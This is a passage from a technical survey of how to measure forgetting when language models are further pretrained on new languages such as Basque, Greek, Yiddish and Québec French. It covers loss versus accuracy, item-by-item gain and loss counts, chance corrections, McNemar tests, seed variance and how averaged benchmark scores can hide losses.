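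$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(a_i \mid c_i, q_i)\right)$$

They calculated loss separately for right and wrong answers. A model that has learned the material should have a low loss on right answers and a high loss on wrong ones. In the run with English, loss on wrong answers rose early, while loss on right answers held steady or fell slightly. In the run without English, both rose sharply in the first few steps, at the same time as the Copain collapse. Both later settled at a higher level than in the run with English, with a much smaller gap between them. So the damage did show up in the loss once it was computed on text in the same format as the test.

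The weights followed the same pattern as the loss. Elhady and colleagues measured the distance between each layer's current and original weights. In the run without English, this distance was 7 times as large as in the run with English at step 100, and 15 times as large at step 1,000. The run without English changed the weights more in its first 10 steps than the run with English did in all 10,000.

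Two remedies support the idea that this early jump does the harm. One is to include English for only the first tenth of training, which in Arabic even left Copain higher than including it throughout (39.66% against 32.60%). The other uses no English at all and holds the weights back. After every step, or every ten steps for Arabic, it replaces them with a weighted average of their earlier and current values:

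$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 0.92\,\theta_{\text{earlier}} + 0.08\,\theta_{\text{current}}$$

For Llama 2 7B in Basque, this gave a perplexity of 2.98, 34.89% on the exams and 42.66% on Copain, about as good as training with English. Results elsewhere were less consistent. Lowering the learning rate was a poor substitute. At a tenth of the usual rate, Copain ended at 29.43%, but Basque perplexity stopped at 8.29 and the exam score did not improve on the starting model's.

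A retention check based on loss alone could miss such damage. The loss curve in the added language looked normal, so it can't be used to measure retention. Loss on held-out English would probably have risen in the run without English, as it did for Ibrahim and colleagues, but Elhady and colleagues do not report it. Even a low English loss would not rule out the damage, because lists of solved examples are rare in ordinary text and contribute little to the average. A developer would do better to run a test like Copain within the first few hundred steps as well as at the end. Mundra and colleagues saw a milder version of the same early dip in a different kind of model. Its English scores fell, then recovered as training continued with 20% English.

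### Where stronger starting models narrow the gap

Training with or without English made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B. Its Basque exam scores were 55.75% and 54.84%, and its Copain score barely changed in either run. Gemma 2 9B was in between, with a gap of 3.4 points on the exams and 6.6 on Copain. Model size does not explain the differences, since Llama 2 13B, the largest of the four models, had the widest exam gap, at 7.3 points.

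Elhady and colleagues think a model forgets less when it already handles the new language well. If a model knows some Basque, new Basque text differs less from its earlier training data, so its weights don't have to change as much. They cite starting perplexities in Basque of 2.18 for Llama 3.1 and 2.28 for Gemma 2, against 23.64 for Llama 2 7B. The models have different vocabularies, so these perplexities are not strictly comparable. Starting exam scores show the same pattern, at about 42% for the two newer models and 27% for Llama 2 7B. The study did not train a newer model on a language it barely knows, so it can't show whether current models forget less in general or only when they already know some of the language.

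### When loss rises and accuracy improves

Loss can also make a model look worse than it is. Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, trained a 13-billion-parameter English-Japanese model on biomedical papers, in separate English and Japanese runs. The training added a subject rather than a language, but the measurement problem is the same. They wrote multiple-choice questions from facts in the training documents and tracked both loss and accuracy on them.

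On questions that closely follow the wording of the documents, the loss on sentences with the correct answer fell at first and then rose again, a usual sign of overfitting. Accuracy kept improving well after the loss began to rise, and by the end of training it had risen from 36.1% to 59.6% in English and from 45.7% to 75.9% in Japanese. This is possible because the model chooses the option with the lowest loss, however high that loss is. Zhao and colleagues divided the loss of the correct option by the total for all four options, and this ratio followed accuracy closely. The loss on the wrong answers grew faster than the loss on the correct ones. They call this loss shielding, and it stopped helping once the losses on all the options had become very large.

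Their model trained on the same half-billion tokens four times, which encourages this kind of overfitting, so developers who train on a large corpus only once should see less of it. But even with a single pass, lower loss does not guarantee greater ability. In the Québec French study, the run with the best perplexity had the worst reading comprehension.

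## Counting answers gained and lost, and allowing for chance

If a model gains 50 correct answers on a 1,000-question test during continual pretraining and loses 50 others, its accuracy stays the same. To detect these gains and losses, evaluators store the starting model's answer to every question, give the adapted model the same questions, and compare the answers one by one.

### Four outcomes for each question

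Every question ends up in one of four groups.

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before training | Kept | Lost |
| Wrong before training | Gained | Never right |

With $N$ questions, the change in accuracy is the difference between two of these counts:

$$\Delta = \frac{n_{\text{gained}}-n_{\text{lost}}}{N}$$

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for reporting both counts because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The counts also allow a stricter measure of retention. A ratio of two accuracy scores lets newly gained answers stand in for lost ones, while the item-by-item version counts only the answers the model had at the start:

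$$\text{Retention} = \frac{n_{\text{kept}}}{n_{\text{kept}}+n_{\text{lost}}}$$

Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, show that a small average change in accuracy can hide larger gains and losses. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on labelled examples, not raw text. After fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions, they retested it on 512 questions from each of four other tests covering science, common sense and arithmetic. On average, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

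They also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 1,024 examples of a Chinese stance-detection task at five learning rates, with two runs at each.

| Learning rate | Gain on the new task, points | Mean accuracy change on four other tests, points | Retention of right answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.1 | 97.0 |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −0.7 | 94.7 |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −2.0 | 89.6 |
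| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −3.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −28.0 | 32.9 |

At a rate of 0.000003, accuracy on the other tests fell by only three points, but the model got wrong nearly 18% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The lowest rate gave both the largest gain and the best retention, so these runs show no trade-off between the two. The odd figure of 3.3 in the second row is the average of two runs that differed by about ten points, although only the random seed had changed.

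### News questions from before and after a cutoff

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* applies the method to continual pretraining that uses only English text and aims to teach models new facts over time, not new languages. The researchers took six open models of one to eight billion parameters and trained them on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its original training text ends. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of questions generated from daily news, and split the questions at the cutoff. The table gives the results on true/false questions about events before the cutoff, as shares of all the questions.

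| Model | Gained, % | Lost, % | Net, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy barely changed, but about one in six of its answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On the four-option questions about the same period, Llama-3.2-3B had a net loss of 2.6 points, so even the direction of the change can depend on the question format.

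The figures for OLMo2-7B need caution because the counts imply a gain of 16.7 points, while the paper's separate list of accuracies shows a gain of 7 points, from 62% to 69%, on the same questions. For Gemma, the counts imply a gain of 7.7 points, but accuracy rose by at most 4. The two sets of figures agree for Llama-3.1-8B.

The text describes the losses as shares of the answers each model originally got right, but the table divides by all questions. Llama-3.1-8B started with 74% right, so a loss equal to 8.5% of all questions is about 11% of its original right answers.

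The training text probably explains part of the mostly positive results. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new crawls had never appeared in an earlier one. The rest had been crawled before, so much of the text may have worked as replay. A model trained on Basque or Greek gets far less replay from its training text.

### How many answers change by luck

A changed answer need not mean that the model learned or forgot anything. Suppose a model knows none of the answers to a four-option test and guesses at random before and after training. On each question, it has a $\tfrac14$ chance of being right the first time and a $\tfrac34$ chance of being wrong the second time. About 18.75% of the answers therefore count as lost, and by the same reasoning 18.75% count as gained. If the model guesses on a share $g$ of the questions both times, and each question has $k$ options, luck alone is expected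 to produce this share of changes in each direction:

$$g\cdot\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Guessing has a larger effect on true/false questions, where pure guessing in both rounds would produce 25% gained and 25% lost. The chance correction used for average scores gives an estimate of $g$. Llama-3.1-8B scored 74% on true/false questions, which implies that it answered about 48% from knowledge and guessed on 52%. Two independent rounds of guessing would then produce about 13% gained and 13% lost, higher than the observed 8.2% and 8.5%. The same calculation gives between 13% and 22.5% for the six models, more than any of them lost.

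The losses may not all be luck, because the formula assumes that the second guess is independent of the first, and a model whose weights have barely changed will mostly repeat its earlier guesses. The true number of lucky changes is between zero and the formula's figure. Still, these counts are not enough evidence for the paper's claim that forgetting is real at the level of single answers.

The same problem affects its main finding about gains and losses. Gain and loss rates had a correlation of 0.68 across 191 pairs from different models, learning rates and training settings. The fitted line implies about 0.6 extra answers lost for each extra answer gained. The researchers attribute this to facts sharing the same weights, so storing a new one disturbs old ones. That may be right, but a larger change in the weights also reshuffles more guesses, which adds to both counts and makes the correlation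 weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks.

Harmon and colleagues try to subtract the lucky changes. They estimate the share of lucky right answers before training, multiply it by the share of wrong answers after training, and take the result away from the observed losses:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

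Here $a$ is accuracy as a fraction and $F$ is the observed share of lost answers. Besides $F$, the formula needs only two accuracy scores and the number of options. In their example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with 10% of the answers lost. They give the corrected loss as about 6%, but the formula gives $0.10-\tfrac{0.2}{3}\times 0.3 = 0.08$, or 8%.

The correction also removes too little when the model guesses independently on the same questions both times. If a model knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test, both before and after training, and guesses the rest, it scores 55% both times. It guesses right before training and wrong afterward on $0.6\times 0.1875 = 11.25\%$ of the questions, but the formula subtracts only $0.15\times 0.45 = 6.75\%$. The remaining 4.5% is counted as forgetting, although the model forgot nothing. The formula assumes that a lucky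 guess has the average 45% chance of being wrong the second time, but a question the model has to guess has a 75% chance.

Chance affects these counts most when scores are lowest. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), which uses Welsh as its new language, attributes only about a third of its base model's MMLU accuracy to knowledge. That corresponds to a score of about 33%. At that score, independent guessing before and after training would change nearly 17% of the answers from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right.

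### Testing whether the two counts differ

In 1947, the psychologist Quinn McNemar published what is now a standard test of whether a net change is more than luck. As *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains, its null hypothesis is that a correct answer is as likely to be gained as lost. The test ignores questions with the same result both times, because they provide no information about the difference.

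*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a small example. On 20 problems, a new method fixes 8 that the old one got wrong and breaks 1 that the old one got right, and the methods agree on the other 11. Accuracy rises by 35 points. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the nine changes would behave like nine tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1, in either direction, is

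$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{9}{8}+\binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = \frac{20}{512} \approx 0.039$$

This is just below the usual 5% threshold. With many changes, evaluators can use an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies to two ways of scoring the same test items:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{\text{gained}}-n_{\text{lost}}|-1)^2}{n_{\text{gained}}+n_{\text{lost}}}$$

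A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The news study lists 13,442 true/false questions from before the cutoff, so its percentages can be converted into approximate counts. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 1,102 answers and lost about 1,143, which gives $40^2/2245 = 0.7$, so there was no detectable net change. Llama-3.2-1B gained about 1,035 and lost about 1,371, which gives $335^2/2406 = 46.6$. Its fall of 2.5 points is therefore far larger than chance in the answers would produce.

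Guessing adds noise to the test but doesn't bias it, because chance gains and losses are equally common when the model's knowledge stays the same. The test can't detect forgetting that is offset by equal gains, because it only compares the number of gains with the number of losses.

A non-significant result does not show that a model kept its abilities, because the test set may be too small to detect a loss. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compares two commercial models on German questions and finds a gap of 14.3 points that is not significant (p = 0.39). To show retention, an evaluator has to choose a loss small enough to ignore and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* does this for average accuracy on thirteen general tests. It sets the limit at one point and reports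 a 90% interval for the change of −0.1 to +0.7 points. This supports the paper's claim that the model kept its general ability on average, at least for training on more recent English.

### The same questions in two languages

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 5.7 billion tokens, 92% Yiddish and 8% English. They then compared it with the starting model by asking both for the dictionary forms of the same Yiddish words.

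| Kind of word | Number | Starting model, % right | After training, % right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past participles with *ge-* | 236 | 5.1 | 50.8 | below 10⁻²⁹ |
| Forms of the definite article | 291 | 15.5 | 28.2 | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Irregular forms of "to be" | 460 | 8.9 | 20.0 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Regular forms of "to have" | 163 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 1.0 |

The participle scores correspond to 12 right answers before training and 120 after. The model can have lost at most those 12, so it gained between 108 and 120. For "to have", it got 138 words right both times, so it could have lost and gained none, or as many as 25 each way. All of these tests measure gains in Yiddish, not losses in English.

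To measure both gains and losses, an evaluator can ask the same questions in both languages and record how the model's answer to each one changed in each language. The invented numbers below are for a mostly English model before and after continual pretraining on Chinese, tested on 1,000 four-option questions in English and in a careful Chinese translation.

| | Chinese: kept | Chinese: lost | Chinese: gained | Chinese: never right | Total |
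|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English: kept | 370 | 40 | 110 | 70 | 590 |
| English: lost | 15 | 12 | 13 | 30 | 70 |
| English: gained | 12 | 5 | 15 | 18 | 50 |
| English: never right | 23 | 13 | 22 | 232 | 290 |
| Total | 420 | 70 | 160 | 350 | 1,000 |

English accuracy fell from 66% to 64%, with 50 answers gained and 70 lost. McNemar's statistic is 3.0, so this fall could be due to chance. Chinese accuracy rose from 49% to 58%, with 160 answers gained and 70 lost. McNemar's statistic for this rise is 34.4.

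The table's individual cells add information that its totals lack. Of the 160 Chinese gains, 110 are questions the model answered correctly in English both before and after training, so it probably already had the knowledge and learned to use it in Chinese. The 15 questions gained in both languages are the best candidates for new knowledge. In the second row, the model answers 28 of the 70 lost English questions correctly in Chinese after training, which suggests that it kept the knowledge but became worse at using it in English.

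The model lost twelve questions in both languages, which looks like true forgetting, though about 11 of these losses could be luck if it guessed on 300 of the questions. A model that guesses in both languages, before and after training, has a probability of $(\tfrac14\times\tfrac34)^2$, or 3.5%, of losing a given question in both.

This table needs the same questions in both languages. With MMLU for English and C-Eval for Chinese, an evaluator can count gains and losses and run McNemar's test on each exam separately, but can't trace a fact from one language to the other. Unmatched questions can also exaggerate the gap between languages. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) adapted several models to Greek and initially found that one scored 17.5 points lower in Greek than in English. Most of that gap arose because the English questions were an easier mix.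 When they held the questions fixed and varied only the language of the model's reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points.

### Separating knowledge from luck

Asking a question again can reveal a lucky answer, but the evaluator has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, or let the model sample its answers at random. Many evaluators have the model pick its most probable token at every step, so repeating the identical question often produces the same answer. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos regenerated 5,156 answers this way, every one came out identical. If a question has four options and the correct one moves to a different letter each time, a guesser has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all four versions right.

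The starting model also has to be tested more than once. Suppose an evaluator tests it once, trains three adapted versions, and counts a question as forgotten when all three get it wrong. If the starting model got a question right by luck, all three versions will get it wrong with probability $(\tfrac34)^3$, or 42%, even if training changed nothing.

The other way is to read the model's probabilities. For each question, an evaluator can compare the probability of the right option with that of the strongest wrong one:

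$$m = \log P(\text{right option}) - \max_{\text{wrong}}\log P(\text{wrong option})$$

An answer counts as right when $m$ is above zero. If the two probabilities go from 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.26, the answer changes from right to wrong, but $m$ falls only from 0.04 to −0.04, and the model was guessing both times. If they go from 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.10 and 0.80, $m$ falls from 2.9 to −2.1, and the model has lost the answer or its ability to give it. The margin also shows losses that accuracy misses, such as a fall from 2.9 to 0.1, where the model still picks the right option but only barely.

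Neither method can distinguish lost knowledge from a failure to answer in the expected format. Harmon and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code might answer a question about the US president and then write code, which made the answer hard to extract. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the problem, so some of the apparent losses were failures to elicit knowledge the model had kept.

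### Repeating the training itself

McNemar's test checks whether the result would hold for the same adapted model on other questions. A developer also needs to know whether it would hold if the same training were run again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked this after building several training sets to improve their Greek scores. They trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial LoRA weights and the order of the examples. Their score is the average over maths, common sense and logic on a 1,000-question Greek set.

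| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point spread is larger than any effect of data or training recipe that they measured, and this one control invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. Much of the bad run's deficit may be due to formatting, since that model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions.

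They then calculated how many runs per recipe a developer would need to detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, which they put at 4.4 points. The constant $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and $z_\beta\approx1.28$ gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 11 runs of each recipe for their largest single comparison, 6.3 points, and about 40 for a 3.2-point difference, both more than they had the resources to run.

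These numbers are rough because three runs are too few to estimate $\sigma$ precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits, the formula gives anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs for the 6.3-point difference.

One accuracy effect stood out. Six models trained only on worked reasoning averaged 73.6, while nine trained on worked reasoning and then on ordinary conversation averaged 66.7. A permutation test, which reshuffles the models between the two groups to see how often chance produces a gap this large, gave a p-value of 0.0008. But the two groups used different mixes of training sets, and when the researchers compared only models within the same version, the p-value rose to 0.125.

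The 7.7-point spread shouldn't be applied to every kind of training. When the researchers in the news study retrained two models, the scores moved by at most 1.5 points, compared with original gains of 4 and 5 points. Their scoring doesn't depend on the model writing an answer line, which may partly explain the smaller spread. Even a 1.5-point change casts doubt on small results, such as the 1.4-point fall on English MMLU that Chen and colleagues measured in a single run after training Llama 3 8B on Chinese.

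### What the Greek models lost in English

Kirouane and Petrocheilos state in their abstract that "nothing was forgotten". They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on about 118,000 examples, including some English as replay, so their results can't show how much a model would forget in continual pretraining on raw Greek text. They do show how a claim of full retention can rest on averages. Each model was tested on five English benchmarks before and after training, and scored by probabilities, without generating text. The last column below gives the share of its MMLU margin above 25% that each model kept.

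| Starting model | English average, before → after | English MMLU, before → after | MMLU change, points | MMLU margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 85.1 → 85.2 | 83.9 → 82.6 | −1.3 | 98% |
| Gpt-OSS-20B | 75.7 → 76.7 | 70.8 → 65.8 | −5.0 | 89% |
| Nemotron Nano | 78.4 → 76.4 | 69.9 → 60.5 | −9.4 | 79% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 82.0 → 80.9 | 75.8 → 69.7 | −6.1 | 88% |

The claim roughly holds for Qwen. The other three models lost 5 to 9 points on MMLU, a broad test of English knowledge, and this was their largest English loss, according to a caption in the paper. The averages stayed close to flat because scores rose on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two commonsense tests. Gpt-OSS gained 11.4 points on HellaSwag alone.

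Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute most apparent forgetting to answer format, and they have some evidence for this. Gpt-OSS lost 16 points on English MMLU, but adding a small set of examples that end with the requested answer line cut the loss to 5. The remaining 5 points are unexplained, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos report no similar repair for the two Nemotron models. The seed experiment doesn't show that the losses are due to chance, because it measured Qwen's written answers in Greek, not probability scores on English questions. Each released model comes from a single run, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but all four models' scores moved in the same direction.

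Counting question by question would show even larger losses. Nemotron Nano's English MMLU score fell by 9.4 points, so it got wrong at least 13% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Each newly correct answer would raise that figure, because it offsets a loss in the overall score.

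## Task-by-task results and the losses that averages hide

The Greek models of the last section kept a steady English average because gains on two commonsense tests made up for a loss on a knowledge test. Any average can do this. If a suite has $K$ tests and test $k$ carries weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, the average changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\Delta_k$$

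When some of the changes $\Delta_k$ are gains and others are losses, the weighted average can rise, fall or stay flat depending on the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, and leaving a test out of the suite sets its weight to zero.

*COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) combines 23 tests of French and scores each model by the plain mean of its results. The smallest test has 30 questions and the largest 63,190, so one question in the smallest counts as much as about 2,100 in the largest. Seven of the tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, so that skill makes up 30% of the score. Only two concern the meaning of Québec expressions, so a model that lost four points on each would lose about a third of a point overall. Beauchemin and colleagues warn that their single score does not account for differences in difficulty and size, and that it mixes the French of France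 with that of Québec. A model that can do almost nothing can also get a respectable-looking mean. Random answers scored 31.2, and 12 of the 95 models tested scored lower, including CroissantLLM, a small French-English model.

### Paired tests for Québec French

CroissantLLM was also one of the nine models in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, the study of Québec French from November 2026. The others were three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers adapted each model with LoRA on exactly 30 million tokens of Québec text, which was formal in one set of runs (out-of-copyright literature, Québec Wikipedia and a newspaper) and informal in another (mostly web forums, with some social media, video comments and transcribed speech). They averaged all results over three random seeds.

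Each Québec test has a standard French counterpart in the same format. In the expression tests, the model picks the meaning of an idiom from ten definitions, with 4,633 Québec idioms in one test and 4,938 standard French idioms in the other. In the grammar tests, it picks the correct sentence from two that are nearly identical. Because the formats match, a model that had only become worse at multiple-choice questions should lose points on both tests in a pair.

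The table gives the results for expressions, ordered by the models' starting scores on Québec idioms. The scores are macro-F1, an average over the possible answers that runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Québec idioms, before | Québec change, formal text | Québec change, informal text | Standard French change, formal text | Standard French change, informal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5 | +8.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +4.8 |
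| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2 | +1.5 | −3.4 | +0.7 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 | +0.3 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | +1.4 | −4.3 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7 | +1.4 | −4.3 | −1.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0 | +0.1 | −6.1 | +0.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7 | +1.5 | −3.8 | −0.2 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 | −0.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1 | −2.2 | −7.8 | −0.9 | +6.5 |
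| Mean | 32.8 | +1.2 | −4.0 | +0.1 | +5.0 |

Training on informal Québec text lowered the Québec score in eight of the nine models and raised the standard French score in all nine. An evaluator using only the standard French test would have missed every one of those losses. Averaging the two tests would also have hidden most of them, since the average rose slightly in six models and changed by +0.5 overall.

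Scores moved in opposite directions, so a general loss of test-taking skill is an unlikely cause. This is weaker evidence that the models lost knowledge of Québec idioms. The researchers suggest that regional vocabulary is rare in informal text, which would explain why the models didn't improve but not why they got worse. The scoring compares the probabilities of the candidate answers, so training on forum posts could also have changed which definitions the models assign higher probability, regardless of what they know about the idiom.

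With formal text, only CroissantLLM improved by much. The researchers conclude that weaker starting models gain more, and the two strongest models' scores did fall. But the pattern rests largely on CroissantLLM. Among the other eight models, the changes ran from −2.2 to +1.5, and Qwen2.5 7B gained as much as the much weaker 0.5B version. The researchers used a single LoRA configuration that makes small changes to the weights, and they caution that it may understate what larger models could learn. The unadapted Qwen2.5 14B scored higher on Québec idioms than any of the adapted models. Grammar scores changed little, by at most 2.0 points on the Québec test and 4.8 points on the standard one, or about 12 of its 255 sentence pairs.

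### Which text taught the expressions

The researchers used CroissantLLM to find out which part of the corpus mattered. As they replaced formal text with informal text a quarter at a time, the score on Québec idioms fell from 35.7 to 33.9, 33.7, 32.2 and finally 28.2, close to the starting model's 27.5. Doubling the half-and-half mixture to 60 million tokens added only 0.1 points.

They then removed one kind of text at a time and topped up the rest to keep the total at 30 million tokens. Without the literature, the idiom score fell from 33.7 to 28.3, which removed most of the gain. Without Québec Wikipedia, which is twice as large, the score was 33.8. They think the older, richer vocabulary of the literary works includes the traditional expressions in the test, though they did not check how often those expressions occur in each source.

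The run without literature also had the best perplexity on held-out Québec text, 10.46 against 15.91 for the full mixture, but the lowest idiom score of the six runs compared. The researchers take this as a warning against judging adaptation by perplexity. They attribute the lower perplexity to the removal of dense literary prose, which made the held-out text easier to predict. That implies the two runs were scored on different texts, so the lower figure is not evidence that the model predicts Québec French any better. Perplexity can be used to compare training mixtures only if the held-out text is the same for all of them.

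### A flat average under replay

The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of CroissantLLM's 30 million training tokens with standard French text to see whether this replay would protect the model's standard French. The table gives the results on four general French tests.

| Training | Reading comprehension | Film-review sentiment | Paraphrase detection | Mixed-source sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
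| Starting model | 56.2 | 50.4 | 35.5 | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| Québec text only | 40.8 | 50.8 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 39.0 |
| 10% replay | 45.8 | 47.7 | 36.2 | 25.4 | 38.8 |
| 25% replay | 48.1 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 25.4 | 38.7 |
| 50% replay | 50.1 | 43.1 | 35.7 | 25.4 | 38.6 |

As the replay share rose from zero to a half, the average across the four tasks fell by only 0.4 points because gains and losses largely cancelled out. Reading comprehension gained 9.3 points, while film-review sentiment lost 7.7. The researchers describe paraphrase detection as static, although it lost 3.3 points, most of them with the first 10% of replay.

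The effect of half replay on the average depends on how the tests are weighted. Half replay would raise the average by 2.0 points if the film reviews were left out, but lower it by 3.6 points if reading comprehension were left out. If every question counted equally instead of every test, half replay would lower the average by 1.8 points, because the two sentiment tests contain 97% of the questions. Reading comprehension, the test with the largest change, has only 178 questions.

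### Was reading comprehension lost?

The researchers' most striking example of a hidden loss comes from the same 178 yes/no questions, each about a given passage. After training on formal text only, CroissantLLM improved on Québec idioms but fell 18.5 points on reading comprehension, from 56.2 to 37.7.

How much of this was a loss of comprehension depends on how macro-F1 works. For each possible answer, the evaluator computes

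$$F_1=\frac{2\,n_{\text{right}}}{n_{\text{given}}+n_{\text{true}}}$$

where $n_{\text{given}}$ is the number of times the model gives that answer, $n_{\text{true}}$ is the number of questions for which it is correct, and $n_{\text{right}}$ is the number of times the model gives it correctly. Macro-F1 is the mean of the score for "yes" and the score for "no". Suppose a model answers "yes" to everything, and "yes" is correct for a share $p$ of the questions. Its score for "no" is zero, and its macro-F1 is

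$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2p}{1+p}+0\right)=\frac{p}{1+p}$$

| Share of questions whose correct answer is the one the model always gives | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3 |
| 55% | 35.5 |
| 60% | 37.5 |
| 65% | 39.4 |

The study does not state how many of the 178 questions have "yes" as the correct answer. If 108 do, a model that always answers "yes" scores 37.8, almost exactly what CroissantLLM scored after training. That split is plausible, because about 62% of the answers are "yes" in BoolQ, the English test from which this one derives, and the same proportion here would give 38.3. A balanced test could also produce a score close to CroissantLLM's. With 89 questions of each kind, a model that answered "no" eight times and was right five of those times would score 38.4.

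The adapted model most likely scores 37.7 because it gives nearly the same answer to every question, so much of the fall is probably a shift in answer preference. A model that understood nothing and guessed "yes" and "no" equally often would score about 50, so lost comprehension alone would not explain a score below 40 from a model that used both answers about equally. Only a count of the adapted model's "yes" and "no" answers could confirm this.

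Accuracy might not have fallen at all. Suppose the correct answer was "yes" for 108 questions and "no" for 70, and the starting model got 69 of the "yes" questions and 34 of the "no" questions right. Its accuracy would be 57.9% and its macro-F1 would be 56.2, the published figure. If training made it answer "yes" to everything, its accuracy would rise to 60.7% while its macro-F1 fell by 18.4 points. In this example, the starting model does only slightly better than a coin toss, so it had little comprehension to lose.

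The researchers write that replay restores logical inference, but the recovery from 40.8 to 50.1 ends at about the score of random guessing and may only mean that the model went back to using both answers. At a 25% share, replaying a mixture of French and English worked as well as replaying French alone (48.0 against 48.1), so whatever replay restored did not depend on training on more standard French.

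At least two of the other three tests have the same problem. On paraphrase detection, the starting model scored 35.5, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer if that answer were right 55% of the time. On the mixed-source sentiment test, which COLE scores with three possible answers, every run scored between 25.1 and 25.5. A model that always gave the same answer would score 25.4 if that answer were right 62% of the time. These two tests may be measuring CroissantLLM's default answer and very little of its ability, which would also help keep the four-test average flat.

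A simple safeguard is to publish how often the model gave each answer, along with its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the "yes" questions and on the "no" questions. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, however many of the questions are "yes" questions.

### Thirty-six training mixes

Averages can also hide a difference between recognising the right answer and producing it. In *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind MoE-CT, trained 36 models to compare kinds of training text. They started from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 2 7B and Viking 7B, which was originally trained mainly on Nordic languages, English and code. They trained each model separately on three sets of languages, using either ordinary writing or pairs of translated sentences, with or without added programming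 code. Each run used about 100 million tokens, not counting the code.

Each model was tested on translation and on sorting news headlines into seven topics. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average scores for three groups of languages: those with a lot of available text, a medium amount, and little. The translation scores are BLEU for translation into English.

| Training | Topic accuracy, %: high / medium / low | BLEU: high / medium / low |
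|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6 / 65.9 / 56.9 | 28.0 / – / – |
| Ordinary text | 64.2 / 52.5 / 52.0 | 25.5 / 18.6 / 15.3 |
| Ordinary text and code | 68.5 / 62.8 / 62 | 25.4 / 17.6 / 14.9 |
| Translated pairs | 71.4 / 64.1 / 62.9 | 7.5 / 2.6 / 0.7 |

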